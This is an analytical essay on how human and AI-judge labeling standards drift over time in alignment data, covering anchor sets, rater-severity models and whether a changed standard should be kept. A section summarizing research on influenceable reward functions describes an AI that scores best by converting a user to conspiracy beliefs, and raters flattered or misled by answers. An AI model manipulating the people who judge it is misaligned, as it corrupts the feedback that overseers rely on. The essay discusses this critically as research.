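Even a good correction of the average leaves many individual labels wrong. Sunkavalli calibrated each version of the AI essay judges on 100 essays that people had also scored. On average, this removed even the largest false decline between versions, with an error of at most 13 points in 95% of trials. But a particularly harsh judge calibrated the same way still wrongly failed 10% of essays and wrongly passed 16%. This is a problem for training because a reward model learns from individual labels, and a corrected average doesn't identify which of them are wrong.

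Sunkavalli also found that 20 anchor essays were usually enough to detect four of the five version changes he studied, while the smallest change needed about 100. A developer can therefore use a small set to flag a change, but needs a larger one to correct a trend.

### When the shift differs between answers

The calculation assumes that strictness increased by the same amount, in log-odds, for the anchors and the live answers, which could easily be false. Suppose 25% of the anchors are so harmful that raters always flag them, 55% so harmless that raters never do, and 20% borderline. If raters flag a quarter of the borderline anchors in the first period and three quarters in the second, the total rises from 30% to 40%, as in the example, but only because of the borderline anchors.

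If only 10% of the live answers are borderline, the stricter standard added five percentage points to their flagged rate. The old standard would have given 31% instead of 36%, so the share of harmful answers rose slightly after all. The developer can reduce this error by having several raters label a sample of live answers to estimate what share are borderline, then weighting the anchors to match.

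Severe and mild cases can also shift by different amounts. Sunkavalli found that AI judges were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones in two sets of English essays, showed no such pattern in a third and did the reverse in a fourth. A single correction for all essays would have been wrong for much of the scale in three of the four sets.

A developer can avoid part of the problem by choosing the anchors at random from the first period's live answers. Raters in the second period would then judge old and new live answers by the same current standard, flagging 40% of the old and 36% of the new. The new answers would be less harmful by four percentage points on that standard, however unevenly it had changed. With 400 anchors, the 40% is still uncertain by about five points either way. A random sample may also contain very few severe answers, so I would use it alongside a set chosen for its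 range.

### Models for ratings

With two periods and one pool of raters, the developer can do all this by hand. With many periods and changing staff, it needs a model. For labels of harmful or acceptable, a simple version is:

log-odds that rater j flags answer i in period t = h_i + s_t + a_j

Here h is how harmful the answer is, s is how strict raters generally are in that period, and a is how much stricter the rater is than others. The developer sets s to 0 in the first period and keeps each anchor's h the same in every period. For marks from 1 to 5, the model needs a cut point between each mark and the next, as in Fariss's model, and the cut points can change from period to period.

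Raters who work in more than one period allow the model to separate s from a. If the whole staff changed between two periods, no calculation could separate the effect of a stricter norm from that of stricter raters. The developer could still correct the trend, because the anchors measure both effects together, but it wouldn't know whether to examine its guidelines or its recruitment.

Educational testing has used models of this kind, called many-facet Rasch models, since the 1980s. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) applied one to ratings that OpenAI had collected to compare 19 sources of news summaries, including several AI models. Fifteen raters had scored the summaries from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. A model called T5 had the highest raw average of the AI models. After the Rasch model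 adjusted for how strict each rater was and how much of the scale each used, two AI models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries.

The new ranking is also uncertain. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish apparently fitted the model to each source separately because a version that included the source couldn't be estimated. The results are therefore comparable only if the raters were, on average, equally strict with every source. Their model also has no term for time, so it can't detect drift.

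*A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2022) lets each rater's strictness change from one period to the next. Each new level is likely to be close to the previous one, as in Fariss's random walk for countries. The model also estimates how much each rater tends to change, which a developer could use to see who needs retraining. Uto reports more accurate estimates than with earlier models, which treated a rater's strictness in different periods as unrelated.

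Uto's model would need anchors before a developer could use it to track progress. It assumes that examinees' abilities come from the same bell curve in every period, which is reasonable for one exam that raters mark over several days but not for answers from successive AI models, which are supposed to improve. Without anchors, the model would tend to attribute better answers to more lenient raters. The version of Fariss's model in which every cut point could move had the same weakness.

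The random walk can also hide sudden changes. Pemstein and colleagues tried linking neighbouring years in V-Dem's ratings of political killings, and Germany's good scores after the war raised its scores for the years of the Holocaust, even though every expert had put those years in the worst category. If new guidelines change the standard overnight, a model built for small steps would spread the change over the periods before and after. The developer knows the date of the new guidelines, so it can allow a larger step there.

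Crowdsourcing projects often use a different model, published by Philip Dawid and Allan Skene in 1979. It assumes that every item has one true label and estimates how often each rater flags harmful items and passes harmless ones. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) adds the difficulty of each item to the model.

The Dawid–Skene model can identify a careless rater, but it isn't designed for a standard that changes for everyone at once. Suppose three raters pass a borderline answer in 2023 and three others flag it in 2026. If the developer runs the model on each year separately, the result is that the answer was harmless in 2023 and harmful in 2026. If the developer runs it on both years together, the model treats at least one group as mistaken, although both groups may have followed the standard of their time.

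### Models for comparisons

A general increase in strictness cancels out when raters compare two answers, so there is no cut point to correct. Instead, the developer has raters compare the same pairs of anchors in each period and uses their choices to estimate how much weight they gave to each quality.

The most useful pairs involve a trade-off, such as a helpful answer with some risk and a safer answer that helps less. In the earlier example with answers A and B, the riskier answer's chance of winning fell from 62% to 38%, or from 0.5 to −0.5 in log-odds. The two answers differ by one unit of harm and one unit of helpfulness, so either a rise of 1 in the weight on harm or a fall of 1 in the weight on helpfulness could explain the change. The anchors therefore also need some pairs that differ mainly in harm and some that differ mainly in helpfulness.

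These pairs don't show whether answers have improved over time. To measure that, raters have to compare some old answers directly with new ones to the same prompts, in one sitting.

### Checking the correction

The developer should then estimate the shift again with each anchor left out in turn, and with each topic left out in turn. Suppose that half the anchors concern medicine, that raters flagged 30% of these in the first period and 50% in the second, and that the rate for the other anchors stayed at 30%. The rate across all anchors again rises from 30% to 40%. The shift disappears when the medical anchors are left out, so the developer would know not to apply it to every topic. If only a tenth of the live answers are medical, and raters flagged 36% of both medical and other answers, the live rate on the old standard is about 34%, not the 27% that results from applying the overall shift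 to every topic.

The model should also be tested on simulated labels, where the true trend is known. One simulation could have answers become less harmful while raters become stricter, to check whether the model detects both changes. The next should break one of the model's assumptions, for instance by letting the standard change for only one topic. This shows how large an error to expect if the assumption fails, but not whether it holds for real raters. Fariss's simulation had the same limit.

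If the developer suspects a particular cause of drift, it can test for it with an experiment. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued that pessimism about democracy worldwide makes experts rate their own countries too harshly. *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 334 V-Dem experts by asking a random half about the global trend before asking about their own country. Those experts rated their country 0.31 on a scale from 0 (democracy has declined substantially) to 1 (it has improved substantially), compared with 0.35 in the other half, a difference that could be due to chance.

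The experts who answered the global question first did become gloomier about their country's restaurants, by 0.08 on the same scale. So the question affected their mood but did not clearly affect their judgement of the subject they knew well. This is mildly reassuring, but the 95% interval for democracy includes a fall of up to 0.11, and one survey question is a weak substitute for years of bad news. A developer could run a similar test by showing some raters news about AI accidents before they label the anchors.

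### When a fixed answer doesn't stay the same

Some anchors go out of date. An answer that correctly named a country's prime minister in 2023 may be wrong in 2026, and raters who then mark it down haven't changed their standard. An unchanged answer can also become more dangerous. For example, an explanation of a weakness in an encryption method may be harmless until someone works out how to exploit it. Raters who then flag it are responding to new information about its consequences, which resembles an information effect.

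Specialists can review the anchors each period and remove any whose underlying facts have changed. V-Dem largely avoids this problem by leaving country names and years out of its vignettes, and a developer could similarly write some anchors about invented medicines or companies. An old answer may also seem clumsy to raters who have become used to better ones, but this is no reason to remove it, because the anchors are meant to measure this change in raters' expectations.

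Raters may also remember an anchor and repeat their earlier label. The developer would then underestimate the drift and trust the estimate too much. V-Dem's experts can do something similar by dragging one score across many years. Pemstein and colleagues therefore treat any stretch of years in which no expert changes a score as a single observation. A developer can keep a large pool of anchors and show each one to a given rater only once, or again after a long gap. It should also keep the anchors private, because otherwise an AI judge's training data could include them and their labels.

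The anchors need replacing eventually, but not all at once. If the developer used a new set for each step between periods, every step would add error. With 400 independent labels on each side, the margin of error is about 0.29 for one step and 0.65 after five, which is larger than the shift in the example. Keeping a core of anchors through all the periods avoids most of this added error.

### Has anyone done this with alignment labels?

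Researchers have recently begun to apply methods from educational testing to AI judges. Sachdeva and Boudol used 70 reference comments, each with more than 200 human annotations, to place AI models on a scale that human raters had already set. They kept the comments' positions fixed and estimated only how the models used the scale. Among 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more reluctant to call a comment hateful (correlation 0.52). A developer that regularly upgraded its judge might therefore see hate speech appear to decline, although the study compared different models and didn't follow one judge through its upgrades.

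Other studies have applied many-facet Rasch models to AI raters in educational assessment. According to *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), such studies mainly test whether AI raters are reliable and agree with people, which doesn't require tracking a rater over time.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a model similar in form to Fariss's. The model estimates the quality of each text and a separate set of cut points for each version of the judge's prompt, such as a paraphrase or one with a typo. A developer could use the same model to measure drift by having the judge score the same texts each year and estimating cut points for each year instead of each prompt version.

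Nobody appears to have applied a model with yearly cut points, like Fariss's, to the labels used for alignment. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's model of human ratings comes closest, but it holds raters' standards constant over time. V-Dem's model also keeps each expert's cut points constant. V-Dem does check whether an expert's newest ratings differ from what the expert's past behaviour and colleagues' ratings would predict. This check can reveal an expert who drifts away from the others, but it can't detect a change in standard that all the experts share.

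The statistical methods already exist, and a developer could fairly easily combine Uto's model of changing raters with a set of anchors. Getting suitable labels is harder, because the most widely used preference datasets lack dates or repeated answers.

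## When should a changed standard be kept rather than corrected?

A researcher can correct for a changed standard and still prefer the new one. Fariss holds some cut points constant to compare 1985 with 2005, but a reader can accept his trend without wanting monitors to go back to calling beatings "rough treatment". Similarly, a developer who wants to know whether a model's answers improved between 2023 and 2026 has to judge both years' answers by the same standard, but it needn't be a good one. The developer does have to decide which year's raters were right when choosing what the next model should learn.

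### One estimate, two directions

In the earlier example, the raters' standard shifted by 0.44 in log-odds between the two periods. Subtracting 0.44 converts the new labels to the old standard, and adding 0.44 converts the old labels to the new one.

| Standard applied to both periods | Live answers flagged, first period | Live answers flagged, second period |
|---|---|---|
| First period's | 30% | 27% |
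| Second period's | 40% | 36% |

The fall in log-odds is the same in both rows, so either standard can be used to measure the trend. The choice does matter in training. If 45% of raters would flag an answer under the first standard, 56% would flag it under the second, so switching standards would change its majority-vote label from acceptable to harmful. The estimate of 0.44 gives no reason to prefer either label.

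If raters start objecting to different things, whether the share of bad answers rises or falls can depend on which standard is used. Suppose 10 of every 100 answers from the 2023 model are insulting and another 20 offer a hasty diagnosis. For the 2026 model, the figures are 15 and 10. Raters in 2023 object only to insults, while raters in 2026 object to both faults. The share of bad answers rises from 10% to 15% by the 2023 standard and falls from 30% to 25% by the 2026 standard. The developer should publish both trends, because whether the model improved depends on how bad a hasty diagnosis is compared with an insult.

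### Have the raters learned something?

Suppose a user asks whether it's normal for her boyfriend to read her messages every evening. The model replies that he is probably insecure and suggests that they talk about trust. Most raters accept this reply in 2023, but most reject it in 2026 because it doesn't mention that such checking can be a way of controlling someone.

The later raters may understand the situation better. In *Selmouni v France*, the European Court of Human Rights defended its wider use of "torture" by calling the European Convention on Human Rights a "living instrument" that judges must interpret "in the light of present-day conditions". By that reasoning, the developer should train on the 2026 labels and need not conclude that the 2023 raters were careless.

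This argument has a weakness, because a rise in expectations doesn't show that the higher expectations are right. Each further step needs its own defence. According to *New Court, New Thresholds, New Obligations*, the court's 2005 judgment in *Nevmerzhitsky v. Ukraine* concerned a handcuffed prisoner whom staff force-fed through a tube. The court called this torture whether or not anyone intended the suffering, a very different standard from its earlier case law. Someone could agree with the court about Selmouni and still disagree about intention. The court at least has to publish its reasons, while a rater usually gives only a label.

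### When categories of harm widen

The raters may also have stretched the idea of abuse too far. The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) illustrates it with bullying. In the 1970s, bullying meant children deliberately and repeatedly mistreating someone with less power. The term later spread to workplaces and the internet, which Haslam calls horizontal creep because the concept now covers new kinds of behaviour. It also came to include single or unintentional acts, which he calls vertical creep because the concept now covers less severe behaviour.

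Haslam and his co-authors think that widening the concept of harm can bring neglected suffering to light, but can also trivialise severe harm and make people overly sensitive to minor harm. *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* describes these two interpretations as rival political narratives, one about growing moral concern and the other about growing fragility. A rise in the share of answers that raters flag is compatible with either narrative.

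Complaints about creep can also be too sweeping. Haslam and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of studies that diagnosed the same people under successive editions of the DSM, the American manual of mental disorders. This resembles having raters relabel anchors. It found that the criteria did not loosen overall between 1980 and 2013, although those for autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and a few others did. A developer should therefore check each topic separately before concluding that raters have become oversensitive.

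*Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention* (Kitsik, 2025) responds to such worries by arguing that wider categories do little harm to communication. For example, Spanish speakers use *dedos* for both fingers and toes and don't confuse the two. Kitsik thinks the dispute is about which problems deserve a community's limited attention. Words such as "harassment" and "human rights" provoke emotion, and institutions have promised to deal with whatever they cover, so widening their meaning directs money and effort to more problems.

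A company that has promised to prevent abuse will likewise change more of its model's answers once "abuse" includes reading a partner's messages. But Kitsik's reassurance about communication works less well for labels, because speakers can call something "slightly" abusive, while a rater who must choose between "harmful" and "acceptable" has no way to show degree. If she marks the reply about the boyfriend as harmful, it gets the same label as instructions for stalking someone. A developer that asks raters to grade severity can widen the category without treating everything in it alike.

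### When the AI changes its judges

The raters of 2026 may have spent three years talking to AI models, some of which may have told them that reading a partner's messages is abusive. Their labels would then partly repeat what they had learned from the models. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that we can't tell whether an AI respects people's agency or shapes what they want just by checking that it satisfies their expressed preferences.

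Such influence could reinforce itself. *Revisiting the Semantic Severity of Anxiety and Depression* describes a similar hypothesis about mental illness, in which high estimates of its prevalence lead to awareness campaigns, the campaigns lead more people to see their troubles as illness, and the estimates rise again. With AI, strict labels could produce strict models, which would make their users stricter, and some of those users would become the next raters.

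Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* which version of a person should judge an AI's behaviour if the AI can change that person. In one example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer, or leave him alone. The table shows how he would score each choice before and after he becomes a believer.

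| The AI's choice | Score before the change | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Leave him alone | 10 | −100 |
| Show him conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

If the AI adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, converting him scores -100 at the first step and 100 at every later one. Over three steps, converting him totals 100 and leaving him alone totals 30, so the AI does best by converting him.

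Judging everything by Bob's original view would prevent this, but it can cause what Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in", where the AI holds people to their old views even after they have good reasons to change them. In the messages case, the model would keep treating the checking as insecurity. Judging everything by the final view gives the AI an incentive to change people so that they approve of it. Carroll and colleagues think standard training on human feedback resembles judging by the final view, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

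The resemblance is weaker for drift over several years, since training doesn't reward a model for changing the opinions of future raters. But a developer that always follows the latest labels would do nothing to stop such a change, and frequent retraining might not help, because once Bob believes the conspiracy theories, he will ask for more of them.

Carroll and colleagues then give a different example with the same scores. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge beforehand but wants it once she has more energy. Many people would follow Bob's preferences from before the change but Diana's from after it. No rule that uses only the scores can do both, because the scores are identical. Likewise, we can't tell from a shift of 0.44 in log-odds alone whether to keep the new standard, because the shift could come from raters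 like Bob or raters like Diana. A fuller description would separate the two cases, for instance by including whether Bob's new beliefs are true, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that developers could collect everything relevant.

One comparison of eight rules for choosing whose judgement counts found that each can either reward unwanted influence or make the AI too cautious. The most careful rule allows the AI to act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as having no AI, which means the AI does nothing in both stories.

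A similar rule for labels would be to train only towards answers that raters from both years accept. This would work better for the messages than for Bob. The model could suggest a conversation about trust and add that regular checking is sometimes a way of controlling a partner. The raters of 2023 might well have accepted that answer too. The rule would fail on questions where no answer is acceptable to both years' raters.

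### Labels as evidence about a standard

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers shouldn't treat preferences as the target of alignment. People's preferences can drift, or change because people learn, reflect, adapt to bad circumstances, or deliberately adopt new values. Only learning and reflection give us a reason to consider the later preferences better informed.

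A rater who labels an answer is usually judging whether it is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than reporting what she wants for herself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore regard labels as evidence about how well an answer meets a standard. They want developers to aim for standards that suit the AI's role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on.

For a general assistant, they suggest that such a standard would include helping people make informed choices without making the choices for them. The reply about the boyfriend fails by that standard in either year, because it leaves out something the user needs to know. But a reply ordering her to leave him would also fail, even if the 2026 raters loved it. Under the agreed standard, the new labels can therefore be right about one answer and wrong about another.

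Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reject simple majority voting on harm. If most raters don't notice a form of discrimination, a model trained on their votes won't avoid it, so it may be better to choose raters whom the harm affects most. People who have lived with a controlling partner probably know more about what a partner's checking can lead to, but they might also see control where there is none.

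Standards can still drift under this proposal, because people can renegotiate them or come to read "harmless" differently. But a written standard has a date and can include reasons. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) similarly distinguishes codebook definitions, which change meaning deliberately and at once, from the natural changes of meaning in a community. If the developer's 2026 guidelines told raters to reject replies that excuse surveillance, the developer can examine the argument for that rule instead of guessing why raters changed. A deliberate change can still be bad, as critics said of the State Department's instructions for its 2024 reports.

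### Learning from nine centuries

A developer that always corrected labels back to an old standard would preserve that standard's moral errors. A model trained on majority opinion in a slave-owning society might have defended slavery, and would have kept defending it if the developer had adjusted all later labels to match that opinion. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose that AI systems avoid this by learning how moral views change.

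ProgressGym uses 18 language models trained on historical texts, two for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, to stand in for people of the time. It summarises each model's values in 19 numbers, based on the model's answers to moral questions. In one task, an AI has to match the values of each century in turn. In another, it has to predict later values. A third task also retrains the stand-ins on the AI's output, to imitate its influence on people.

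The results don't yet show that forecasting helps. On the task of anticipating later values, extending past trends scored 29.5 with one training method, against 23.3 for following each century's values. With another method, following did slightly better, scoring 31.7 against 31.3. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and note that the stand-ins reflect historical trends only to a limited extent.

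A more basic problem is that they score progress by closeness to the values of later centuries, which assumes that later values are better. The task with influence also gives the AI credit for moving people towards those values sooner. They still describe their approach as value-neutral, because they don't assume in advance which direction moral progress takes. In the messages case, this approach would favour the raters of 2026 because they came later. If the raters of 2029 had become used to surveillance and accepted the reply again, it would favour them instead.

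### Facts, reasons or habit?

The developer needs evidence about why the raters changed. The table gives a test for each explanation of the rejected reply.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| New facts | Show people research on message-checking that they hadn't seen | Many who accepted the reply now reject it |
| New reasons | Have people who accept the reply and people who reject it exchange arguments | Rejection gains more people than it loses |
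| Habituation | Show the reply to some raters among severe cases and to others among mild ones | Mainly the second group rejects it |
| AI influence | Have randomly chosen raters discuss relationships with a current model for several weeks | They reject the reply more often than other raters do |

If new facts explain the change, the developer hardly has to choose between standards. Suppose researchers found that many people who check their partner's messages later become violent. The 2023 raters would probably have rejected the reply too if they had known this, so the developer can use the new label without deciding that their values were wrong.

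Reasons are harder to test, because people can invent a justification for a judgement they have already made. The developer can check whether raters apply their stated reason to new cases. Raters who object to secret control over another adult should also object when a woman reads her boyfriend's messages, but perhaps not when a parent checks a six-year-old's tablet. The developer can also check whether raters' answers changed on unrelated topics. Haslam and colleagues report that people with a broad concept of bullying tend to have broad concepts of trauma and prejudice too. If raters became stricter about all of these at once, a general sensitivity to harm is a likely explanation. A change only in answers about relationships would suggest a fact or reason specific to relationships.

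Habituation should depend on what else raters have been reading, as it did for the students in Levari's experiments, whereas a good reason should hold regardless of what they read before. But a single session can't reproduce three years of gradual change, so a negative result wouldn't rule habituation out. The test for AI influence has the same limit, and by 2026 it may be hard to find raters who have never used a chatbot. None of these tests can be run on the raters as they were in 2023. A developer could make later comparisons easier by asking raters now to explain each judgement on the anchors in a sentence.

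Even a clear result wouldn't settle which standard is right. An AI may have changed raters' minds by telling them something true that they could check, rather than by wearing them down through repetition. Habituation can also lead people to notice real wrongs. Haslam suggests that people began to count subtler prejudice as racism partly because violent bigotry had declined, and the subtler forms may still be unjust. Someone at the developer therefore has to make a moral judgement and defend it. They should keep the 2023 labels, with their dates, beside the new ones, because without them nobody could reverse the decision if it proved wrong.
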